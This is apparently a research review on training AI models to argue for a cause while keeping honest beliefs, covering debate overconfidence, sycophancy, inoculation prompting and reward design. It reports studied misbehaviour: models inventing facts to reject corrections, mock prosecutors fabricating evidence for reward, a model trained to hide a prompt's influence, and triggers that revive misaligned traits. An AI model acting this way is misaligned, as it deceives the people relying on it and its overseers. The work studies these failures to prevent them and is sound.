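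Carro and colleagues found contrary evidence when they had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own answer and one against it. GPT-5 usually judged that the argument against the model's own answer was clearer, was more relevant and offered more evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opposing side more. The researchers suggest that defending a position the model doesn't believe might take more elaborate argument, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to models.

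When models could choose which side to argue, they often abandoned their own answer if the description of the judge suggested that the judge would disagree with it. They rarely did so without such a description. So they could argue against their own stated view when doing so seemed useful.

These results leave open whether the campaign's model would argue more persuasively if it believed its case. If it would, rewarding persuasion could also shift the model's stated belief towards the cause, even though nobody rewards the belief directly. This would resemble the theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. If models argue just as well for positions they reject, this pressure would be weaker, and a campaign could more easily have an effective advocate whose own assessment hadn't changed.

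The debate format also mattered. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing, probably because nobody could answer the last speech. A model trained on objections and replies also always speaks second.

### What judge accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies measure whether the judge reaches the right answer or whether a solver's answers improve, not whether a debater still weighs evidence fairly after the debate. A judge can do well even if both debaters are biased, because each presents what the other leaves out, as opposing barristers do in court. In every debate that Arnesen and colleagues ran, one debater defended a wrong answer and received a higher reward the more confident the judge became in it.

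Debate training may do less damage to a model's own judgment than the campaign's training. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters defended right and wrong answers equally often, so their reward didn't favour any one conclusion. Having an opponent also reduces the reward for some false claims, and a model has to read the story in order to quote it. But a model could just as easily learn a general habit of defending whatever it has just said. Human debaters who heard the other side for an hour still gave answers that favoured their own.

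Adding an opponent wouldn't be enough to balance the campaign's training, because the model would still argue for the charge every time, much as the maths critic always gained from an unfavourable verdict. The opponent might stop the model from inventing asthma figures, but not from slanting its reply to the official.

The story task offers a simple way to test this, because every question has a known answer. Researchers could have the trained debater and the trained consultant each argue for a wrong answer, then run the before-and-after test proposed for the campaign's model, replacing the university study with a passage that contradicts that answer. If the debater's estimate fell at least as much as the untrained model's, but the consultant's fell less, then training against an opponent would have protected the model's own assessment as well as the judge's.

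## Do arguing models know how strong their case is, and do they yield to good objections?

The maths critic in the debate-training experiment rarely accepted a solution as right, although the same model could learn to judge solutions fairly when researchers rewarded it for that. So an advocate model may be able to detect weaknesses in its case that its arguments don't reveal, and the council official might find this out by asking it for a probability. This works only if arguing hasn't distorted the probability and the model changes its answer when somebody gives it a good reason.

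### Confidence in winning a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so the bets should have averaged 50. They then repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself.

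| Opponent | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy of itself, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

A model might have some reason to think it can outdebate a different model, but not a copy of itself. When the prompt told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their first bets averaged 50, but the average rose to almost 56 after one round of rebuttals. The small rise after that could be random variation.

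The timing of the bets may explain part of the increase. Each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so at its final bet it had read three of its own speeches and only two of its opponent's, though a careful bettor would allow for the missing speech. The human debaters at the tournaments seem to have made a similar mistake, judging the motion by the arguments they happened to have.

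Human debaters are also overconfident. Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep reported in 2007 that American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, close to the opening bets of models debating copies of themselves. The students' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets of models debating other models. Prasad and Nguyen interpret this as a sign that people adjust their estimates more to the circumstances, though some of the variation could be noise.

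Prasad and Nguyen reduced the problem by telling models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could. Confidence then rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67 to 70, though the models still started well above 50. He and colleagues had less success asking models to consider that they might be wrong. Prasad and Nguyen's prompt may have worked better because it asked for particular reasons, as the exercise that helped the litigants did.

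These bets are about winning a debate, which a model can do without being right. The AI judges awarded about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, but they often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdict on the same debate. Prasad and Nguyen therefore can't tell which of two confident models was mistaken, only that at least one was. A congestion-charge model could correctly predict that it would win over an audience of residents while giving the clean-air claim a probability of 50%. The official has to ask for that probability separately to find out whether arguing has changed it.

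### Discussions that have a right answer

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models released in 2026. In several recent, related experiments, models discuss questions with known answers. The models don't defend assigned sides, but researchers can compare the models' confidence with the correct answers.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the models' stated confidence rose by about 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Some of that difference may arise because the successful discussions started with higher confidence, which left less room for it to rise. But even the unsuccessful discussions ended with confidence at nearly 90%, so anyone relying on it would have had little warning that the answer was wrong.

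*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that models' confidence in the second round of discussion correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were correct 63% of the time, but those given with at least 90% confidence were correct only about 58% of the time.

Discussion can also make confidence less informative. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares models that discussed a question with models that reviewed their own answers alone. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model that worked alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After discussion, the difference was 1.4 points.

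High confidence doesn't always stop a model from changing its mind, however. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated problems about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate then corrected it. A model that kept its answer after criticism was no less confident than before, which looks like stubbornness, but models that changed their answer usually became more confident too. So the congestion-charge model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how it will respond to the university study, and a tester has to show it the study to find out.

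### Calibration after post-training

Overconfidence in debates may partly come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Early work, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, found that models were well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Post-training raised the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 3.7 percentage points on average, but widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. Putting the questions in a chat format widened the gap by almost 3 more points.

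The damage varied a lot between models. With post-training and the chat format, the Brier score of Llama 3.1 70B worsened from 0.12 to 0.14, while that of Gemma 3 4B worsened from 0.20 to 0.42. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a possible cause from earlier research: the models that score answers during post-training tend to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. A simulated resident who found firm statements persuasive would push the campaign's model toward confident answers in the same way.

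They also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, models rated an answer 16 to 27 points more likely to be correct when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. This happened with all four answers, including ones the model would never have picked. So the official could get a less inflated estimate by pasting the campaign's claim into a new conversation as someone else's and asking how likely it is to be true.

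Post-training doesn't have to leave a model badly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were impossible to work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

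Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), was one of the newest. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a campaign that picks a small model to save money may have a poorly calibrated model even before tuning.

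Models also become more overconfident as questions get harder. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that the GPT model it tested was overconfident by 11 points on standard tasks and by 37 on hard ones. The Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points on standard tasks and overconfident by 20 on hard ones. People show the same pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that overconfidence has to grow if confidence falls by less than accuracy does. Whether a charge cleaned a city's air is a hard question, so good calibration on easy facts would be weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on it.

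### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That gives them no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model give a probability q that its answer is right, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected penalty is:

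- if it says 95%: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27
- if it says 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- if it says 50%: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

Honesty costs least, and this holds for any probability. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model's answer doesn't affect the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when q equals p, so the model minimizes its average penalty by reporting p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between q and c, and p were 70%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

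The penalty also has to leave the model with a reason to find the right answer. Under the formula above, an honest model's expected reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p², which rises with its chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this incentive could fail under the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, because its penalties have no upper limit. With that rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns 0.

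In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while training with the added penalty made it substantially better and kept accuracy about as high. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in the training. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) builds on it by training debating models to state calibrated confidence and use each other's stated confidence.

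A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but it can't correct the belief. Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters using a quadratic scoring rule, and their answers still favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. Training a model with such a rule can reduce its overconfidence, because an overconfident model keeps losing reward over thousands of repetitions until it changes. But this training needs questions with known answers, so the campaign would have to hope that calibration learned on other questions carried over to its claim about pollution.

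### Too much and too little resistance

The same model can give in to an empty objection and resist a good one. It might drop a correct statement about bus speeds because a resident replies "I don't think so, are you sure?", which gives no reason to doubt the statement. It might also keep its position when the official shows it a sound study against it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured both faults against Bayes' rule. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. They had invented the other model, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy. In half the trials Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half they replaced that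 answer with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing its own answer, with no advice, made it overconfident by 21 points. On an easy task about odd and even numbers, when the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, Gemma usually corrected the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying.

Gemma also overreacted to contradiction. When its first answer was hidden, advice that agreed with that answer moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule would, and advice that disagreed moved it 2.6 times as far. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, or 63% confidence. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 36%, and the model would switch answers. Even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy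 as 50%, which should have made the advice irrelevant, Gemma switched in most cases where its initial confidence was below about 77%.

These biases partly cancelled out. When Gemma received contrary advice, its final confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low if that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high if it was visible. An evaluator who looked only at the case where the answer was visible might conclude that Gemma responds to criticism fairly well. Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in GPT-4o.

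The university study gives reasons that a model can examine, which an adviser's accuracy score does not. Still, the result suggests how a long exchange with a resident could affect the answer the official gets. If the conversation is full of the model's own statements in favour of the charge, the model may be less likely to change its position, even when it would change it too easily in a new conversation.

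### Training a model to resist, to accept, or both

A model that gives way too easily can be trained to stand firm. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested what happens when training teaches only that. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns, with instructions to persuade, resist or accept. At each turn they generated several replies and continued the conversation from each one. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that came after it.

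They then paired replies to the same message and trained three models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair. Two were the models that had held the discussions, and the third was the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The higher-scoring reply kept a right answer under pressure in some pairs and gave up a wrong answer after a correction in others. They trained some copies of each model only on the first kind of pair, some only on the second, and some on equal numbers of both. They averaged each result over three training runs. The table gives the results for the largest model.

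| Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong objection | Accepted a right correction | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1%, 40.1% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2%, 55.7% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9%, 43.5% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% |

Training on resistance alone almost stopped the model from accepting valid corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its correct answers, because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The trade-off is clearer in the two smaller models. After training, Mistral 7B kept 65% of its correct answers, up from 25%, but accepted only 22% of valid corrections, down from 66%.

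One published example looks a lot like motivated reasoning. The question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and one model correctly answered Martin Peters. The other, trained only to resist, replied that Peters's goal was really an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. It invented a fact to explain away a correction, much as models with planted claims explained away contradictions.

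Training on resistance alone is closer to the campaign's training than most of the evidence, because every one of the campaign's examples also shows an objection that fails. The main difference is that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' models learned to keep whatever answer they had given, while the campaign's model would learn to keep one particular position. Their test shows that a model trained only on bad objections can learn to reject good ones too, but it counts changed answers, so it doesn't measure how far the model's confidence moved.

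The balanced training worked because the models learned to compare answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the time whether the model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing answers this way works well when the model's probabilities are sound. But if the campaign had already trained its model to assign a high probability to cleaner air, the same rule would lead it to reject a true correction, even after balanced training.

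### Remedies that overshoot

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, the January 2026 study that finetuned models to spot rhetorical tricks, tested them only with false arguments. A model answered a yes-or-no question about general knowledge, medicine or hate speech, then faced up to four attempts to talk it into the wrong answer. After each attempt, the researchers asked the question again separately, because a model can politely reject an argument and still change its answer. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, usually gave in at the first attempt.

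A prompt provided much of the benefit of finetuning. Telling GPT-4o mini to keep its correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised its resistance score to 95%, almost as high as finetuning did. For Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt worked far better than finetuning, with a score of 39% compared with 14%. The prompt refers to correct answers, but a model would presumably also defend a wrong answer it was sure of.

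When the researchers asked for a confidence rating along with each answer, resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, sometimes sharply. Confidence also declined over several turns before a model changed its answer. Asking a model for probabilities may therefore alter the beliefs they are supposed to measure, so a tester should ask the tuned and untuned copies in exactly the same way.

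Training against sycophancy can go wrong more visibly. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion. They asked each question with and without the opinion and counted how often the model's answer changed. Their training reward could be computed without knowing the right answers. The model answered each question 64 times, each time predicting how people would answer. A response received a higher reward if its answer was more common than predicted across the group, and if its own prediction was accurate.

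For SmolLM3, a small open model, this worked well. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. On three of the four other models they tried, answers changed about as often as before. Several variants of the reward also failed:

- When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only surprisingly common answers and dropped the reward for accurate predictions, SmolLM3 ended up giving the same answer to every question. With the prompt used in training, its answers changed 24 points less often, which counts as a large improvement, but its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 24 points more often.
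- With a related reward called Robust BTS, answers changed 11 points more often under an ordinary prompt, and accuracy under pressure fell by 13 points.

A simpler method did at least as well as the successful version. Mytsyk and colleagues also finetuned SmolLM3 on right answers to questions that came with user opinions, where the opinions gave no clue to the answer. Afterwards only 1% of its answers changed, its accuracy under pressure rose by 22 points, and the training took about one eightieth as much computing. But this method requires someone to know the right answers. The examples also teach a model to ignore opinions, which is reasonable when a user gives no reasons, but they don't teach it how to respond to an argument.

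### Why firmness is a poor test

Mytsyk and colleagues chose the version of each model that changed its answers least when the user's opinion was added. For a model called Phi-3, this rule picked a version that had stopped responding to the questions properly. It gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion, so its sycophancy score was perfect. The researchers replaced it with an earlier version after noticing that its accuracy had collapsed, which they could measure only because they had the correct answers.

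Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' models show the same problem, though less obviously. The 70-billion-parameter Llama trained only to resist persuasion adopted 15% of the false claims an opponent argued for, compared with 23% for the model with balanced training and 61% for the untrained one. But when half the objections were right, the resistance-only model answered correctly only 32% of the time, compared with 75% for the balanced model and 58% for the untrained one.

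The campaign's own tests would probably resemble the first kind. Staff have a collection of objections they believe they can answer, and they would check whether the model still defends the charge when given them. Passing would show that the model doesn't back down, but not whether it had weighed the evidence or would have rejected any evidence.

Suppose both models give the clean-air claim a probability of 0.80. When a resident asks whether they are sure, both should stay at 0.80, because the question contains no evidence. If the university's six-monitor study has an even chance of being uninformative, it should lower the well-founded model's probability to about 0.69. A clearly sound study should lower it to about 0.53. The dogmatic model would stay near 0.80 in all three cases, so only the responses to the two studies would distinguish the models.

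## How could a model be trained to advocate and stay honest?

The campaign wants a model that argues for the congestion charge with residents but still lowers its estimate when the council official shows it a sound study. Nobody appears to have trained and tested such a model, but researchers have tested parts of six possible methods on other tasks, and a campaign could combine them.

### Keep the cause out of the weights

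The campaign could leave the model's weights unchanged. It would give an ordinary model a prompt naming the side to argue for, and a retrieval system that finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and adds them to the prompt. The official would use the same model without the prompt or the documents.

Claims in a prompt are easier to overturn than claims learned in training, and they don't carry over to a new conversation. The model may also go along with them while keeping its own assessment. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by translating a model's internal activity into the words it pointed towards. When the original model processed text that treated a false fact from the prompt as true, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared. After they trained the model to accept whatever facts the prompt contained, those words appeared no more than they did for true facts.

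Finetuning also tends to shift a model's other opinions further than prompting does, sometimes to extremes. Graham and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 100 chatty answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country songs. The model then gave extreme views in 51% of its answers to neutral questions, mostly about social groups.

But the documents can be as one-sided as any training set. If the collection leaves out the university study, residents won't hear about it. The campaign would have to include the study and make the retrieval system return it whenever someone asks about pollution.

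A supplier could also train a model to hide the prompt's influence. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a fact in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source. The model then named the prompt less often, even on new kinds of questions. Publishing the prompt would be a better safeguard than relying on the model to mention it.

### Tie the advocacy to an instruction

A campaign might still want to finetune, perhaps because a small, cheap model argues badly from a prompt alone. It could then try to train the model to advocate only when instructed. The best-studied way to do this is inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025. The trainer instructs the model, in the training examples, to show the trait that shouldn't spread, then leaves that instruction out when using the model.

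In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training on them changes the model as a whole less.

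The campaign's instruction might be "You speak for the campaign to keep the congestion charge. Argue its side." Conversations with residents would include this instruction, but the official's wouldn't.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on persuasive writing. They trained a model on replies from r/ChangeMyView that were both persuasive and abusive, with an instruction in the training prompts to write something mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions they tried made the trained model less abusive than a baseline that only added a safety instruction after training. Those four also made it slightly more persuasive, according to a grading model.

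The wording of the instruction affects how well the training works. In a separate test on agreeing with users' maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and using the one that brings out the trait most strongly. That strength correlated with the success of the training at 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions.

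Experiments in 2026 showed that the trait remains in the model and can come back. Some concerned emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

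That suits an advocate, because the campaign wants its instruction to bring the trait back. But other instructions can bring it back too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, but they often did when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In the same way, the official might set off the advocacy by saying "Don't speak for the campaign".

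Kwon and colleagues found that the best predictor of which instructions will do this was how closely an instruction reproduced the model's internal state during training. Similar wording isn't a reliable guide. In the smaller of their two models, similarity of internal state had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning.

Mixing in neutral examples doesn't solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, if the campaign's neutral examples were all about cooking and geography, the model might still be unfair about roads while being fair about everything else.

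A better approach is to show the model what to do without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took examples free of the unwanted trait, 5% of the set, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired these examples with varied prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation instruction, and paired all the others with the instruction itself. In all six tests, including one on sycophancy, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts other than that instruction than it did with ordinary inoculation. It still appeared more often than in a model trained only on examples without the trait.

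For the campaign, the clean examples would be impartial answers about the charge, some of them under prompts such as "You are not speaking for the campaign." All of them would have to be impartial, because when Dymkiewicz and colleagues let examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set, the trait spread much more. The opposite mistake, putting clean examples under the instruction, did little harm.

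They also tied the trait to a password. Even the most effective wrong password brought out the trait much less than the right one. An official is unlikely to type the password by accident, so a password might work better than an instruction in ordinary words.

Another option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can train and later detach. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on the unwanted trait, held it fixed while they trained a second on the task, and then discarded the first. The simplest version left fewer unexpected triggers for the trait than inoculation prompting did, but the model also learned less of what they wanted.

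The campaign could use adapters more directly by putting all its advocacy training into one and detaching it for the official. That would restore the original model exactly, without depending on how an instruction generalises. This helps only if the official can be sure that the campaign has detached the adapter.

### Let outsiders decide which objections are right

All these methods confine the advocacy without making it more honest. The campaign's training set also has a flaw of its own, because every objection in it fails. Before staff write any replies, people with no stake in the charge could sort the objections into mistaken, partly right and right. The model would then learn to refute, qualify or concede. Three records might look like this:

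| Objection | Outsiders' verdict | Reply the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone in the city has to pay, even people who never drive." | Mistaken: refute | "No. Only drivers who enter the centre pay. If you come in by bus, by bike or on foot, you pay nothing." |
| "The charge hurts low-paid commuters." | Partly right: qualify | "It does hurt some of them. A cleaner who starts at 5 a.m., before the buses run, has to drive and has to pay. Commuters who take the bus pay nothing and get to work faster. We think the city should exempt night workers." |
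| "The university study found no fall in pollution, so you can't say the charge cleaned the air." | Right: concede | "You're right, and we should stop saying it. The study compared two years of readings with similar cities and found no fall. It used only six monitors in the zone, so it could have missed a small improvement, but we don't have good evidence of one. Our case rests on faster buses." |

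"Right" means here that the objection defeats something the campaign says. It doesn't mean that the city should scrap the charge.

Each record could have a companion record that omits the campaign's instruction and asks the model for a probability. Given the doubts about the monitors, the model's estimate that the charge reduced pollution should fall from 0.80 to about 0.69. A second companion would use a version of the study that found that pollution fell, which should raise the estimate to 0.86. Without this second companion, the model might learn to concede whenever someone mentions a study.

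The best evidence for this proposal is a trivia experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which training a model on both good and bad objections worked much better than training it only to resist objections.

Training a model on honest examples may not keep it honest if it is later rewarded for persuasion. Wei and colleagues finetuned their mock prosecutors on 614 trials without misconduct before rewarding them for swaying the juror. In a 4-billion-parameter model, examples written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced the number of kinds of misconduct per trial by 45%, but most of the benefit faded as the rewarded training continued. Prompts listing the forbidden tactics failed in a similar way. The model would use a tactic in its speech even after its reasoning showed that the tactic was forbidden.

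The sorting could go wrong. The campaign might choose sympathetic outsiders, or a later study might overturn one of their verdicts after the model has learned to concede the point. If the valid objections are all polite and the mistaken ones all angry, the model may also learn to concede to any polite objection, so the set needs some valid objections that are rude and some mistaken ones that are polite.

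### Train on both sides

The campaign could also randomly assign the model a side in each training example, for or against the charge, and state that side in the instruction. The two conclusions would then appear about equally often. The model could learn to argue well while relying only on the instruction to determine which side to take.

Models can learn such a rule reliably. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* using the phrase "Thanks for the question." They first put the phrase in some training answers with no rule for when to use it. After further training that rewarded only correct answers, different runs used it from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to include the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

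Arguing a side is much harder to specify than adding a phrase, and equal numbers of examples for each side don't guarantee balance. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers still moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. The campaign's staff would probably write better arguments for the charge than against it, so opponents should write the arguments against it. Even then, the model might learn a general habit of defending whatever side it has just argued, as human debaters seem to. This habit would favour the charge whenever the official's question came at the end of a conversation with a resident.

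The campaign might not want to pay for a model that also argues well against the charge. A commercial supplier would have less reason to object, because it could sell the same model to both sides.

### What honest advocates disclose

To reward honest advocacy, a trainer has to decide what an honest advocate may leave out. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 covers this for lawyers in court. It forbids them to knowingly make false statements to the court, and it requires them to disclose binding legal authority that directly contradicts their case if the other side hasn't mentioned it. They generally don't have to volunteer damaging facts, because the opponent can present those.

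When no opponent is present, the same rule also requires lawyers to tell the court all the material facts they know, including the ones that hurt their client. A resident talking to the campaign's model is in much the same position as a judge who hears only one side. By this standard, if the resident asks about pollution, the model should mention the university study even if the resident hasn't heard of it.

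Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, in which the model claims in its own voice that something is true. Arguing the campaign's side on request would usually count as a performative assertion, which the rules don't cover.

The distinction protects the official better than it protects the resident. It requires an honest estimate out of role, but it doesn't specify which facts a one-sided argument must include. The lawyers' rule fills that gap. The distinction also depends on the listener knowing the arrangement, and when someone copies a reply from the campaign's website into a neighbourhood forum, readers there lose that context. A line in each reply identifying whom the model speaks for would partly fix this.

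### Pay for persuasion only when the reply is accurate

If the campaign rewards its model for persuading simulated residents, it could subtract a penalty for each false claim. Wei and colleagues tried something similar with their prosecutors, subtracting 0.3 for each kind of misconduct in a trial, such as inventing evidence or making threats. The number of kinds of misconduct per trial fell by 55% to 57%, and by 60% to 72% in models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials.

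The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. Invented facts probably survived partly because the penalty counted each kind of misconduct only once per trial, so a prosecutor that had invented one fact could invent five more with no added penalty. Also, an invention that raised the juror's probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points still increased the prosecutor's reward by more than the penalty reduced it.

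The same thing can happen in the campaign's training. Suppose a resident asks whether the charge has cleaned the air, and s is the change in the resident's support in points, from −100 to 100. An additive reward might be

reward = s − 3 × (number of false claims)

The alternative is to make any reward for persuasion conditional on passing a check:

reward = A × (100 + s)

A is 1 if every factual claim in the reply is accurate and the reply mentions every material fact, and 0 otherwise. The people who sorted the objections would list the material facts for each one. Adding 100 ensures that even an honest reply that loses support scores higher than a dishonest one.

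| Reply | Change in support (s) | Additive reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the null study, then argues from faster buses | +1 | 1 | 101 |
| Leaves out the study and argues from faster buses | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaves out the study and invents a 12% fall in asthma admissions | +6 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves out the study and invents the closure of an asthma ward for lack of patients | +9 | 6 | 0 |

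The additive penalty deters the asthma figure but not the more dramatic invention, which still scores highest. Doubling the penalty would deter that one too, but an invention worth 12 points would then outscore every honest reply. The additive reward also has no term for omission, so it ranks the honest reply last, whereas the conditional reward ranks it first.

The checker doesn't have to catch most inventions. The reply that invents the ward closure earns 0 if the checker catches the invention, but 109 if it doesn't. The honest reply earns 101, which is more on average as long as the checker catches the invention more than 1 − 101/109, or about 7%, of the time.

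Wrongly rejecting true claims is a bigger problem, because it makes vague claims more attractive. Suppose two replies each earn 100 points for mentioning the study. One gains 3 more by adding that many people say the air feels fresher, which no checker can test. The other gains 5 more by adding a precise figure for bus times, but earns nothing if the checker rejects it. The vague reply always earns 103, so the precise one has to pass more than 98% of the time to earn more on average.

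Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this problem in small models. In one of their tests, the model had to say whether a program was correct. It earned b for answering "correct", which nobody checked, and r for answering "buggy" with an example that made the program fail. If p is the probability that such an example passes the check, the simplest prediction is that training favours the honest answer when

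p × r > b

The rule held up well, although some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest because the models got better at finding valid examples.

The campaign could avoid the problem by giving credit for a factual claim only if it has a source that the checker can confirm. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, models rewarded only for proven answers stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. But the models could prove either answer to a puzzle, whereas nobody can prove that a congestion charge is fair. The check would have to exempt such value judgements, so the model might learn to disguise doubtful factual claims as opinions.

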